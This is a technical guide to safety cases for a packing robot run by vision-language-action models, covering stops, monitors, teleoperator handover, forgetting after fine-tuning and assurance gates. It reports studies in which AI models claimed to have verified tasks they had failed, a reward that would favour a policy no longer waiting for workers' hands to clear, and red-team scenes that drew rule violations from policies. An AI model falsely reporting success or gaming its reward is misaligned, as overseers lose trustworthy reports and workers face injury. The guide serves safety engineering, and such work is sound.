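Google DeepMind doesn't present these stops as a substitute for safety hardware. Its page on the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The terms for ER 2 still forbid safety-critical uses. So at the bench, a stop from the reasoning model can add to the stop circuit's protection, but the safety case should not rely on it to prevent cuts.

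Supervision makes more sense for decisions that can wait a few seconds. Parada describes a newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a reasoning model refuses to send the VLA an unsafe command, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The announcement gives no scores for it. The repair company can build its own version from the hazard log by planting a swollen battery or leaving a tool out of its bin, then counting how often the model calls a worker. This version should also include many ordinary kits, because a model that always asked for help would pass all the hazard tests.

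### Whether robots notice their own failures

A robot that reports its own mistakes would make monitoring much easier. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such self-reports in November 2026 with 40 simulated tasks, each with a hidden trap. In one task, the robot has to put cubes into a box, but a transparent lid covers it. General-purpose models controlled the arm directly, using commands and camera images, and had to state at the end whether they had succeeded.

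GPT-6 Astra completed 50.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 86.7% within three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well. In most of their first-attempt successes, the model made an error and corrected it, so these models can often recover from mistakes.

The models did much worse when the failure was hard to see. On two such tasks, they reported success after 85% of failed attempts. In 69% of the false reports by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the reasoning log included an odd observation that the model then explained away. On the task with the transparent lid, for example, Opus 5.5 mistook the lid for the floor of the box, released the cube, and later reported that it had verified the placement. The model had inspected the scene after its last release in only 14% of the false reports. Telling Opus 5.5 to verify every condition raised its success rate from 0% to 13%, while telling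 it the hidden cause raised the rate to 88%.

The two tasks are unusually deceptive, so 85% is not a typical rate of false reports. But a blade underneath a battery is also hard to see, so the robot's message that a kit is complete is weak evidence that the kit is safe. An inspection camera with a different view would provide better evidence, as would weighing the kit, which could reveal a missing tool.

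The inspection has to come after the last item goes in, because the robot at the bench could lay a blade correctly and then knock it out of its slot with the spanner. A check made just after the blade went in would miss this. Across the tasks where Xie and colleagues logged intermediate steps, Opus 5.5 undid a completed step in 36% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra did so in about half. The models rarely restored everything they had disturbed.

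Xie and colleagues reduced GPT-6.1-Sol's rate of false success reports from 22% to 14% by telling it to recheck earlier steps, probe uncertain surfaces and inspect the result before finishing. Such instructions are worth including, but a 14% rate is still too high to support a safety claim about blades.

### Handing over to a remote operator

When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot may need a person to free a tray or finish a kit by teleoperation. The operator has to notice the alarm, work out from the video what has happened, and decide what to do. In driving-simulator experiments by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, people took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control of an automated car when there was no emergency. If the remote operator takes 10 seconds and the arm keeps moving at half a metre a second, it will travel 5 metres before the operator takes control. The robot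 therefore has to reach a safe state on its own, and the operator resolves the problem afterwards.

Having a person watch the robot continuously wouldn't solve this. Norman Mackworth's experiments on radar watch-keeping in the 1940s found that people's detection of rare signals fell within half an hour. Frequent false alarms can also take up all of an operator's time. Someone responsible for ten packing robots, each with three false alarms an hour, would get 30 an hour, and at two minutes each these would leave no time for a real one.

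The company can measure the operator's performance by staging failures at unannounced times. If the operator responds correctly within 30 seconds to 59 out of 59 staged alarms, the company can be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least 95%, provided the staged alarms resemble real ones. Some should come late in a shift, and some while the operator is busy with another robot.

The operator needs authority over the plan as well as the arm. When Google DeepMind tested ER 2, it scored 74.0% with people carrying out its instructions by teleoperation and 60.0% with a VLA carrying them out. The people's skill helped, but evidently couldn't make up for every mistake in the instructions. At the bench, taking control should suspend the reasoning model and cancel the rest of the VLA's current chunk, so that neither can move the arm while the operator is working.

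The connection to the operator's station may fail at any point, so the station should send the robot a short signal several times a second, and the robot should stop by itself when the signals cease. If the robot waits 300 milliseconds without a signal before stopping, and the arm moves at a quarter of a metre a second during teleoperation, the arm travels 7.5 centimetres before the stop begins, plus its stopping distance. When the connection returns, the robot should discard any commands that arrived late and wait for a new one, because someone may have put a hand in the tray in the meantime.

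What counts as a safe way to wait depends on what the robot is holding.

| When the alarm sounds | What the robot does while it waits |
|---|---|
| The gripper is empty | Stays still |
| It holds a blade | Keeps its grip, with the shield over the blade |
| It holds a battery | Keeps the grip force below the battery maker's limit |
| A finished kit is suspect | Leaves the kit in place, with a light telling workers not to close it |
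| A humanoid is standing | Keeps its balance, or crouches if it can do so safely |

Each of these needs a time limit, after which a trained worker at the bench takes over. A blade held in the air for an hour is itself a hazard, and somebody will eventually try to remove the blade.

If the stop circuit has tripped, the remote operator should not be able to restart the arm, because the cameras may not show a hand behind a bin. A worker who can see the whole packing area should press the reset button. The policy should then start again from its usual position, because the demonstrations may not have covered the pose in which the operator left the arm.

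## Keeping the case valid when the model, robot or site changes

Suppose the company adds a fifth kit a few months after the robot starts work. Operators record 30 demonstrations, and engineers fine-tune the policy on them. A programmer who patches ordinary software can usually find every piece of code that uses the changed function and retest only those. That doesn't work for a policy, because the same weights produce all its movements. One training step on the new kit changes the weights by −η∇L_new, where η is the step size and L_new is the loss on the new demonstrations. The loss on the old kits then changes by about

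ΔL_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new.

The robot also gets better at the old kits if the two gradients point in similar directions, and worse if they point in opposing directions. Training won't correct the decline unless the engineers mix in old demonstrations.

Learning a new task is most likely to worsen a robot's performance on an old one when the two look alike but need different movements. In *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on ten simulated tasks one after another, replaying a sample of old data each time. Learning to put a bowl on a plate cut its success at putting cream cheese in a bowl by 24% on average, because the arm began to grab the bowl instead of the cream cheese. Across 80 pairs of old and new tasks, success on the old task fell by an average of 20% in the worst five pairs and rose by an average of 0.1% in the other 75.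 The average loss over all 80 was only about 1%, so the company should look at its worst result for each kit and hazard, not the average.

### How much fine-tuning can erase

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, fine-tuned π0.5 on five tasks in turn with one real arm, and on another five with two arms. They scored performance out of 100, with credit for partly finished tasks. Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, taught a simulated robot to stack blocks after it had learned ten other tasks.

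| Tasks | Before or without later training | After training on newer tasks | After training that also rehearsed old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with one real arm | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 |
| Five with two real arms | 88.0 | 38.3 | 97.2 |
| Ten in simulation | 90.8% | 16.6% | 70.6% |

The simulated policy stacked blocks successfully in 93% of trials, but its success rate on six of the ten old tasks had fallen to 0%. An engineer who tested only the new task would have missed these failures.

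*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports results fairly consistent with these, although its title seems to contradict them. In simulation, VLAs forgot almost nothing when training replayed 20% of the old data. Without replay, success on earlier tasks in one suite fell by about 70 percentage points for π0 and 75 for GR00T.

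Replay protects only the behaviour it includes. If 80 of the company's 5,000 demonstrations showed a hand in the tray, a random 2% sample for replay would have about a 20% chance of containing none of them. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) warns that a limited replay buffer may miss rare or safety-critical states. The company should therefore replay every demonstration on its protected list.

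It can't replay the base model's training data because it doesn't have that data. As a partial substitute, Garg and colleagues let the earlier policy attempt its old tasks, recorded its movements and mixed those recordings into the new training, which produced the 70.6% in the table. The recordings can include the old policy's mistakes, so somebody has to remove the dangerous ones.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's knowledge in ways that don't show during ordinary packing. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), training on robot data alone cut a vision-language model's score on a test of recognising objects in pictures from 88.87% to 0.04%. The test asks yes-or-no questions, and guessing would score far higher than 0.04%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers and may still have been able to recognise objects. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), Karne and Balaji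 found that robot training weakened the internal signal of harmful intent in two families of model, especially when an instruction only implied the harm. The information may still be there in another form, but a monitor that reads activations could miss it.

The same caution applies if the company fine-tunes the reasoning model. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained a small vision-language model on questions about faces. When 10% of the examples had racist answers, the model's misalignment score on unrelated questions rose from 1.4 to 39.1 out of 100. They deliberately chose harmful data, so this is mostly a warning about poisoned or badly filtered data.

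### What each change does to the evidence

In the table, "void" means that the old result no longer supports the claim.

| Evidence | New weights | New embodiment | New site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping time of the arm | Survives | Void | Survives |
| Position of the light curtain | Survives if no tool is longer | Void | Repeat the measurement |
| Cap on gripping force | Survives | Void | Survives |
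| Safety trials | Void | Void | Repeat where conditions differ |
| Red-team results | Repeat every scene | Repeat every scene that still applies | Repeat scenes that depend on layout or light |
| Monitor threshold | Void | Void | Repeat the calibration |
| Demonstration records | Survive, with new entries | Survive, but coverage needs a new argument | Survive, but coverage needs a new argument |
| How often hands and bare blades appear | Survives | Repeat the count | Void |

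When the policy's weights change, the evidence for the stop circuit remains valid because it never depended on the policy's behaviour. Conventional protection therefore makes later updates cheaper as well as making the robot safer. But if the fifth kit contains a saw 10 centimetres longer than the longest knife, the curtain has to move back 10 centimetres.

"New weights" should cover any change to the software that moves the arm, including changes to the number of actions in a chunk, the wording of instructions and the scaling that converts the network's outputs into joint positions. Zhu and colleagues found that changing the scaling between tasks disrupted performance even when the policy had learned each task. Checking the hash of the weights file wouldn't reveal such a change.

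**New embodiment.** Suppose the company has a safety case for a Franka Duo with a Robotiq gripper and wants to use the same weights on an Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands. The Gemini Robotics 2 checkpoint can control both, according to Humanoid.guide. Parada says the SharpaWave hand has five fingers and 22 degrees of freedom, so it can trap a finger in more places and hold a knife in more ways than a two-fingered gripper can. The company would have to repeat the physical measurements and add the robot falling over to the hazard log. If it only swapped one model of Apollo hand for the other, the existing tests of the legs and balance would be a good starting point, though a heavier hand could affect both.

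Unsafe behaviour on one robot is stronger evidence about how a policy will behave on another than a clean test result is. Google DeepMind (2025) found with Gemini Robotics 1.5 that skills can carry over from one robot to another, and unsafe behaviours may well carry over too. If the policy picks up a stray craft knife on the Franka Duo, the company should assume that it will do the same on Apollo until tests show otherwise. A test in which it leaves the knife alone on the Franka Duo is much weaker evidence about Apollo, which has different cameras and can reach further.

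Under conservative Bayesian inference, trials on another robot do little to reduce the testing needed if the two robots are only vaguely similar. For the claim of one misplaced blade in 3,000 kits, 80% prior confidence cut the number of clean kits needed from 9,000 to about 5,200. If trials on the other robot justify only 50% confidence, the number rises to about 9,800, so the earlier trials don't reduce the testing needed.

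Reichwein has written that he would object much less to moving a policy between robots if the humanoid standard included a workable revalidation step whenever the embodiment changes. The company can add that step to its own procedure now.

A second depot may use the same robot and model weights but have different lamps, shelves and working habits. In simulation, Garg and colleagues changed only the head camera, pointing it straight down, and average success fell from 90.8% to 51.6%. Success fell from 94% to 80% at hammering a block, but from 76% to 6% at placing shoes. A few trials of an easy task at the new depot would therefore be weak evidence about the other tasks.

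A site can also change without anyone deciding to change it. A buyer who orders cheaper screwdrivers won't know that they affect the safety case, so the company should give purchasing, maintenance and cleaning staff a short list of changes to report before the robot restarts.

### Policies that learn from their own work

Some policies keep learning after release. The robot attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and reinforcement learning makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the policy can lose behaviour it learned earlier, particularly when the reward covers only a small part of what the pretrained model could do. At the bench, a reward for finished kits would favour a policy that no longer waits for people's hands to move clear.

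*ACCRUE* (2026) reports that its method cut a measure of forgetting for GR00T N1.7 from 0.53 to 0.04. But less forgetting doesn't guarantee safety. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) found that methods designed to prevent forgetting often compromised safety, and that methods designed to respect safety limits tended to cause forgetting of earlier tasks.

Frequent updates also leave little evidence about each version. If the policy changed every night, each version would pack only 240 kits. Even with no harmful events, the upper bound on its harm rate would be about 1.25% per kit. It would be better to keep the weights fixed for a month while the robot collects experience, then train a candidate separately and test it before release.

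The EU Machinery Regulation doesn't define the "self-evolving behaviour" that makes third-party assessment compulsory for safety functions. Intertek (2025) reads it as covering models that learned during training and then stayed fixed, as well as those that keep learning. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it has a commercial interest in this broad reading. A policy that updates itself in service would count even under a narrow reading. Keeping such a policy out of the safety functions should still avoid compulsory third-party assessment, but the Regulation also has general requirements for self-evolving control systems. These systems must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times.

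The European Union's definition of a "substantial modification" includes digital changes, so it could cover ordinary retraining. To qualify, a change must be one the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and it must create a hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. A planned update that leaves the stop circuit unchanged probably doesn't qualify. The company should therefore describe its retraining procedure in the original risk assessment, though it still has to show that each update is safe.

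### Continuous assurance

A safety case on paper can easily fall out of date as the robot changes. Continuous assurance means linking every claim to evidence for a particular version and checking those links whenever something changes.

Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI 2026) proposes automating this with the Composable Assurance Framework. Each piece of evidence becomes a machine-readable record with six fields: the property, a description, the metric, the result, the evidence itself (including a hash of the tested file) and the conditions under which it holds. Software connects the records in a graph. When somebody changes a component, the software finds and rechecks every claim that depends on it, and blocks the release if one fails.

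Zhao built a prototype and worked through one example, a chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents, but did not test it on a robot. In the example, the system alerts the engineers when the live error rate exceeds 3% and restores the previous version when it exceeds 4%. The alerts and rollback would transfer well to the bench, but rechecking only the claims downstream of a change would save less effort there, because almost every claim about the robot's behaviour depends on the model's weights.

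The rules for calculating new results from old ones are more dangerous. In the example, the software combines 8,000 documents at 95% accuracy with 2,000 at 80% and computes a new accuracy of 92% without retesting. That makes sense for a collection of documents, but a similar average over demonstrations would have predicted almost no loss from Garg and colleagues' block-stacking data, when the success rate on old tasks fell by 74 percentage points. For a policy, the software may use such rules to decide what to test, but never to fill in a test result.

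**Safety performance indicators** are measurements taken in service, each with a threshold that, if crossed, puts a particular claim in doubt. The bench might use the following.

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold and response |
|---|---|---|
| The stop keeps moving blades from hands | A moving blade within 20 cm of a hand | One event: stop the robot and investigate |
| The policy misplaces a blade in at most one kit in 3,000 | Misplaced blades found by inspection | Five in a month: restore the old version or inspect every kit twice |
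| Inspection catches 99% of bad kits | Planted bad kits that it misses | Two in 100: repair the inspection before packing resumes |
| Conditions match those in the trials | Monitor alarms on good kits | Twice the calibrated rate: check cameras, lights and bins |

The robot packs 5,000 kits a month, so a policy exactly at its limit would misplace about 1.7 blades a month on average. The indicator would reach five by chance in about 3% of months. If the true rate tripled, it would reach five in only 56% of months, so the company should also watch the total over several months.

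Injuries are too rare to serve as an early warning, and even breaches of the 20-centimetre rule should happen only once in five years at each bench. The company therefore needs to record more common near misses, such as a hand crossing the curtain while a blade is moving, or a worker pulling back in surprise. Workers will report these only if nobody blames them or counts the lost output against them. A sudden fall in reports may mean that workers have stopped reporting near misses.

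Each report should include the software version, the instruction, the monitor's scores and the video from before and after the event. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, and there is no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Good records could also help people at other sites. Under the Machinery Regulation, EU governments must periodically send the Commission information on accidents and serious "close calls". The Commission uses this information to decide which categories of machine need stricter assessment.

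The company can start by running the new policy alongside the old one, with only the old policy moving the arm. Engineers can then compare the two policies' proposed actions in thousands of real scenes. But the old policy keeps the arm in states that it handles well, so this comparison can't show how the new policy's errors would compound if it controlled the arm. The new policy still needs trials with a dummy hand and a staged release like the first one, starting at a single bench.

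The company should be able to restore the old version at any point, along with its scaling, monitor threshold and instructions. The old version is a safe fallback only if the evidence for its safety still matches the site. If the bins have changed since that version last ran, the robot should stop rather than switch back to it.

### When a gate becomes a checklist

One objection to automatic gates is that engineers will work to pass them and stop asking whether the robot is safe. This is a serious problem even when everyone is honest. Suppose a gate requires 600 clean trials. A policy that does something harmful once in 300 kits on average has a 13.5% chance of passing. If engineers submit five slightly different but equally dangerous candidates, the chance that at least one passes is about 52%. The successful candidate's record would show 600 clean trials and omit the other four candidates,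 so the gate has to log every attempt and require more evidence after each failure.

A gate also can't detect that a test has become irrelevant. If the fifth kit includes aerosol cans, every old test could pass even though nobody has considered what happens if the gripper punctures one.

Zhao proposes adding a signed review by an expert, which the software can require but can't produce. This is sensible, but a signature can become a formality too. It helps if the gate can reject updates but not approve them. To approve an update, a named engineer should write a page or two explaining what changed, which claims it could affect, why any reused evidence still applies, and what would show that the engineer is wrong. Somebody outside the team should then try to answer that last question before release. If the reviewers have approved 40 updates in a row without asking for an extra test, their review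 has probably become a formality.

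## A complete safety case worked through with numbers

The packing robot's trials fall a long way short of its target. After 600 kits without a harmful event, the true rate could still be as high as 300 events a year, and the company wants at most 0.01 injuries a year. Other measures have to make up the difference, a factor of

300 / 0.01 = 30,000.

A single hazard may need an even larger reduction factor. The five hazards share the target equally, so each is allowed 0.002 injuries a year, and clean trials don't show which hazard the 300 possible events would belong to. If all 300 involved blades, the required factor would be 300 / 0.002 = 150,000. Most of these events would injure nobody, though. If one in 100 caused an injury, that would account for a factor of 100, and the protection would have to provide the remaining factor of 1,500.

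### What the stop can supply

Let q be the chance that the stop fails to halt the arm when a moving blade gets too close to a hand. q can be at most 1/1,500, or about 6.7 × 10⁻⁴.

Hardware faults use up little of this allowance. Suppose the stop fails dangerously 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, the limit in one option of the revised ISO 10218, and a worker tests it after every 40 hours of work. A fault goes unnoticed for 20 hours on average, so the stop is out of action for about 9 × 10⁻⁶ of the time. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens emergency-stop design whose sensing, logic and power-cutting contactors together fail 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ times an hour, about one-sixtieth of that ISO limit.

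Gaps in sensor coverage matter more. The light curtain protects only the side it faces, so the company closes the other sides with fixed panels and has a dummy arm reach in from every angle a worker might use. If the curtain detects all of 15,000 reaches, the rule of three limits the chance of a miss to 2 × 10⁻⁴. At one reach every ten seconds, the test takes 42 hours. Bypassing the curtain for twenty minutes in a 2,000-hour year adds 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, and bypassing it for a full hour would use three-quarters of the allowance.

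Together these come to about 3.8 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.0011 blade injuries a year. Even if the causes are related, the chance that at least one occurs can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities.

The calculation also assumes that the arm stops in 0.3 seconds. If worn brakes raised this to 0.4, the curtain would be 14 centimetres too close, and a fast reach could arrive before the arm had stopped. The company should therefore measure the stopping time regularly. The calculation depends, too, on the stop having its own sensors and controller, which the policy can't influence.

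A safety case for a humanoid could not include a value for q. Ding and colleagues put a light curtain and a safety controller around a Unitree G1, and found that they could use established methods to assess everything up to the stop command. After that, the stop depends on the robot's own balance software, which has no established failure rate. The whole response took up to about 1.1 seconds. In 12 tests with the communication link cut, the robot came to a balanced standstill every time, but 12 successes are consistent with a fall in one stop out of five.

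### Why batteries have to leave the task

Keeping people at a distance doesn't protect a battery, because the gripper can crush a cell while everyone stands well back.

A monitor doesn't help enough either. The one that Zhang and colleagues built caught 73.4% of unsafe runs on familiar tasks, which would leave

300 × (1 − 0.734) ≈ 80 crushed batteries a year.

If one crushed battery in 100 injures somebody, the limit is 0.2 crushed batteries a year, so 80 is 400 times the limit. Six such monitors would be enough if they failed independently, since 300 × 0.266⁶ ≈ 0.1. But monitors that read the same policy's activations would probably miss many of the same events.

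That leaves two options. The first is a gripper that physically can't squeeze hard enough to damage a cell. The company would have to find the safe force by testing its own batteries with its own gripper fingers. *Physics-Enhanced Deep Learning for Proactive Thermal Runaway Forecasting in Li-Ion Batteries* (2026) reports that the peak force on a cylindrical cell rises with the radius of the object pressed into it, so a narrow fingertip may do damage at a force that a broad one wouldn't. Faster pressing also produced earlier and sharper temperature spikes, but even the fastest presses, at 20 millimetres a minute, were far slower than a gripper closes. A cap on grip force also wouldn't stop the arm from pushing a spanner down onto a battery already in the tray.

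The second option is to take batteries away from the robot. Bloomfield and Rushby give a nuclear example of why this makes a better argument. A civil reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material, which is a much stronger argument than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. The company should choose this option and rewrite its top claim:

> The two-armed robot at the depot's packing bench runs version 1.0 of its software and packs the tools and blades of the four kits, but no batteries, beside trained adult workers. In the twelve months from 1 March 2027, it will cause injuries needing medical treatment at a rate of at most one per 100 robot-years.

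If the company had chosen the cap, the words in bold would read "and handles batteries only with a gripper that cannot exert more than the tested force".

The new claim is narrower, and a worker now has to add 60,000 batteries a year at a separate table. The testers also have to repeat the 600 trials at the new bench, because the policy learned from demonstrations that included batteries and may still reach for where their bin used to be and grasp whatever is there.

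### When factors can be multiplied

Engineers often estimate the frequency of an accident by multiplying. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, gives the usual formula:

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × p₁ × p₂ × …,

where each p is the chance that one layer of protection fails. The product is valid only if the layers fail independently of each other and of the initiating event. At the bench, the initiating event is usually a mistake by the policy.

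Suppose the company had saved money by detecting hands with the policy's own overhead camera, which low sun dazzles for 1% of the shift. The detector misses every hand during that time and none at other times, so tests spread over a whole shift accurately measure a 1% miss rate. The policy can't see hands while the camera is dazzled either, so all its dangerous approaches happen then. The detector catches none of them, and the company still has 300 unprotected approaches a year. Multiplying 300 by 0.01 would give only 3, which is wrong because the detector's misses and the dangerous approaches happen at the same time.

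Partial dependence is more common. If two layers fail with probabilities q₁ and q₂, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows that

P(both fail) = q₁q₂ + covariance of the two failures,

so the simple product is too low whenever the failures tend to occur together. In an example from *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), two software steps each fail 5% of the time. Independence would make both fail 0.25% of the time, but with the measured correlation the figure was 1.67%, almost seven times higher.

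Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, treats shared causes separately when discussing protection at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. If a shared cause defeats both layers with probability q_c, then

P(both fail) ≈ q_c + (1 − q_c) q₁q₂.

If two inspections each miss one bad kit in 100, and do so independently, both will miss about one in 10,000. But if they depend on the same lamp, and it is too dim to show a blade for one kit in 1,000, both will miss about one in 900. A second lamp would improve that rate, while better cameras would hardly change it.

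People can also link failures that look independent. Workers at a bench reach in when the robot fumbles, which is also when the arm is in an unfamiliar position. Their behaviour isn't random, whereas Yu and colleagues state random pedestrian behaviour as context for their driving case. If hands enter during 5% of kits and the policy errs in 0.5%, multiplying the rates as if they were independent gives 15 coincidences a year. If a worker reaches in after every error, there are 300. The dummy hand in the trials should therefore reach in after fumbles as well as at random moments.

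A second VLA checking the first wouldn't be an independent layer either. Zhang and colleagues tested π0.5 on dangerous scenes they had tuned against OpenVLA, and it broke the safety rule in 65.4% of single trials. For scenes tuned against π0.5 itself, the rate was 59.3%.

According to Jahanian's *Dependent, independent, and pseudo‐independent protection layers in risk analysis* (2015), a layer that isn't independent gets no credit in the process industry's usual layer-by-layer analysis. Jahanian considers this pessimistic for a layer that is only partly dependent and recommends fault trees, which can represent shared parts explicitly. For a small company, giving no credit is the sensible default. Following this default, Ding and colleagues kept their humanoid's own laser-based obstacle stop running but left it out of the safety argument because nobody had established its independence.

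### The assembled case

The following case is illustrative. A reader can copy its structure, but should replace every number.

- **Goal 1:** The rewritten top claim, with a limit of 0.01 injuries a year.
  - **Context 1:** The operating domain document lists the parts, bins, lighting, workers' positions and four buttons.
  - **Context 2:** Version 1.0 means the weights, settings and instruction texts in the release file, with their hashes.
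  - **Context 3:** An injury counts whenever it happens, including after a kit leaves the bench.
  - **Strategy 1:** Argue over each hazard separately, allowing each one 0.002 injuries a year.
    - **Goal 2:** The light curtain and stop keep moving blades from cutting workers, whatever the policy commands.
      - Evidence: the supplier's failure rate; stopping times with the longest knife; 15,000 dummy reaches; weekly test log; wiring diagram; inspection of the shield that covers a held blade.
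      - Open defeater: a worker who trips may fall towards the bench faster than the distance calculation assumes.
    - **Goal 3:** The same stop, with a cap on gripping force, keeps the gripper from injuring fingers.
      - Evidence: as for Goal 2, plus force measurements where fingers could be.
      - Open defeater: the engineer measured force on a flat plate, not on a knuckle.
    - **Goal 4:** A raised edge and a screen keep dropped tools away from workers.
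      - Evidence: 6,000 test drops, none of which got past the screen.
      - Open defeater: the arm was still during the drops, and a moving arm might throw a spanner.
    - **Goal 5:** Inspection keeps badly packed blades from the worker who closes the kit.
      - Evidence: 9,000 kits without a misplaced blade; 300 bad kits, all of which the inspection caught; the audit of demonstrations, as support only.
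      - Open defeater: testers misplaced the blades in the 300 bad kits by hand.
    - **Goal 6:** A scale catches stray batteries before a kit leaves the bench.
      - Evidence: six months of bin checks without a stray; 300 trays with a planted battery, all of which the scale caught.
      - Open defeater: a crushed battery might ignite before the tray reaches the scale.
    - **Goal 7:** The list contains every hazard that could use up a significant part of the target.
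      - Evidence: the hazard list, STPA, red-team report and an outsider's countercase.
      - Open defeater: nobody can show that a list of semantic hazards is complete.
  - **Goal 8:** The evidence still applies to the robot at work.
    - Evidence: the change procedure, safety performance indicators and near-miss reports.
    - Open defeater: purchasing staff may not report a new brand of tool.

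The numbers behind Goals 2 to 6 are as follows.

| Hazard | Events a year the evidence can't rule out | Share the protection misses | Share of those that injure | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving blade near a hand | 300 | 0.00038 | 0.01 | 0.0011 |
| Trapped fingers | 300 | 0.00038 | 0.01 | 0.0011 |
| Tool outside the tray | 300 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.0015 |
| Badly packed blade | 20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0020 |
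| Stray battery | 6 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| Total | | | | 0.0063 |

The total is below the target of 0.01, but the fourth column is an assumption. If one event in ten caused an injury, the total would be 0.063, over six times the target. The company also has to estimate the blade figure for a moving arm, because the arm keeps moving when the stop fails.

The table relies on seven statistical bounds, each with up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 35%. Reducing that to 5% would take about two-thirds more evidence for each bound.

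The defeater under Goal 5 is hard to remove. A policy that misplaces a blade in one of every 3,000 kits would take 900,000 kits to produce 300 bad ones. The testers could use an earlier version that misplaced a blade in one of every 50 and need only 15,000 kits, but that version may have misplaced blades in different ways.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, drew on 46 papers to work out what a record of such a doubt should contain. For this one, the company would record who raised it and how, the software version, and the only figure it affects, the 99% detection rate. The record would also include the consequence if the doubt is right. At 90% detection, for instance, badly packed blades alone would cause 0.02 injuries a year, twice the whole target. The remaining entries would be the planned test and its limits, the remaining risk, and the changes that would reopen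 the question, such as a new inspection camera. The robot shouldn't start work until somebody has refuted each defeater or accepted the remaining risk in their own name.

### Ten questions for the reviewer

A reviewer can ask these questions in order and stop at the first bad answer, because a fault in an early answer usually undermines the later ones.

1. **What does the claim cover?** Reject the case if the answer is a model, or a robot "including future updates".
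2. **Who chose the tolerable rate of injury, and when?** Reject it if the company chose the rate after seeing the trial results, or never showed it to the workers.
3. **Which hazards did people outside the team add?** "None" is grounds for rejection, since it usually means that nobody outside the team looked.
4. **What prevents each injury if the policy makes the worst possible movement?** Reject any answer that amounts to "it wouldn't do that", including one that relies on a safety instruction in the prompt.
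5. **What do the policy and its protection share?** A shared camera, power supply or operator is grounds for rejection if the author has still multiplied the factors. HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), part of Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that it is hard to demonstrate independence when the same operator both controls a process and protects against its failure.
6. **What did the trials count, and what did they vary?** Reject a success rate, and reject trials that left the bins and cameras in place. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) found that changes to the scene and images made policies much less safe, while ordinary rewording did far less harm.
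7. **How many harmful events a year could the evidence have missed?** Reject the answer "zero, because we saw none".
8. **When did somebody last test the whole stop, from a hand in the curtain to a stationary arm?** Certificates for the parts aren't enough. Sakharov points out that a successful test of one part doesn't show that the complete function will work.
9. **Which doubts remain, and who accepted each one?** Reject a case with no open or accepted doubts, or one in which "the team" accepted them.
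10. **If the stopping time rose by a tenth of a second, which claims would fail?** Put this to the person who will sign the case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that decision-makers show they can explain, predict and challenge the case, and list what they don't understand. They haven't yet tried out their tests of this on real decision-makers, but the question costs nothing to ask. The right answer is Goals 2 and 3, until somebody moves the curtain. Reject the case if the signatory has to ask a consultant.
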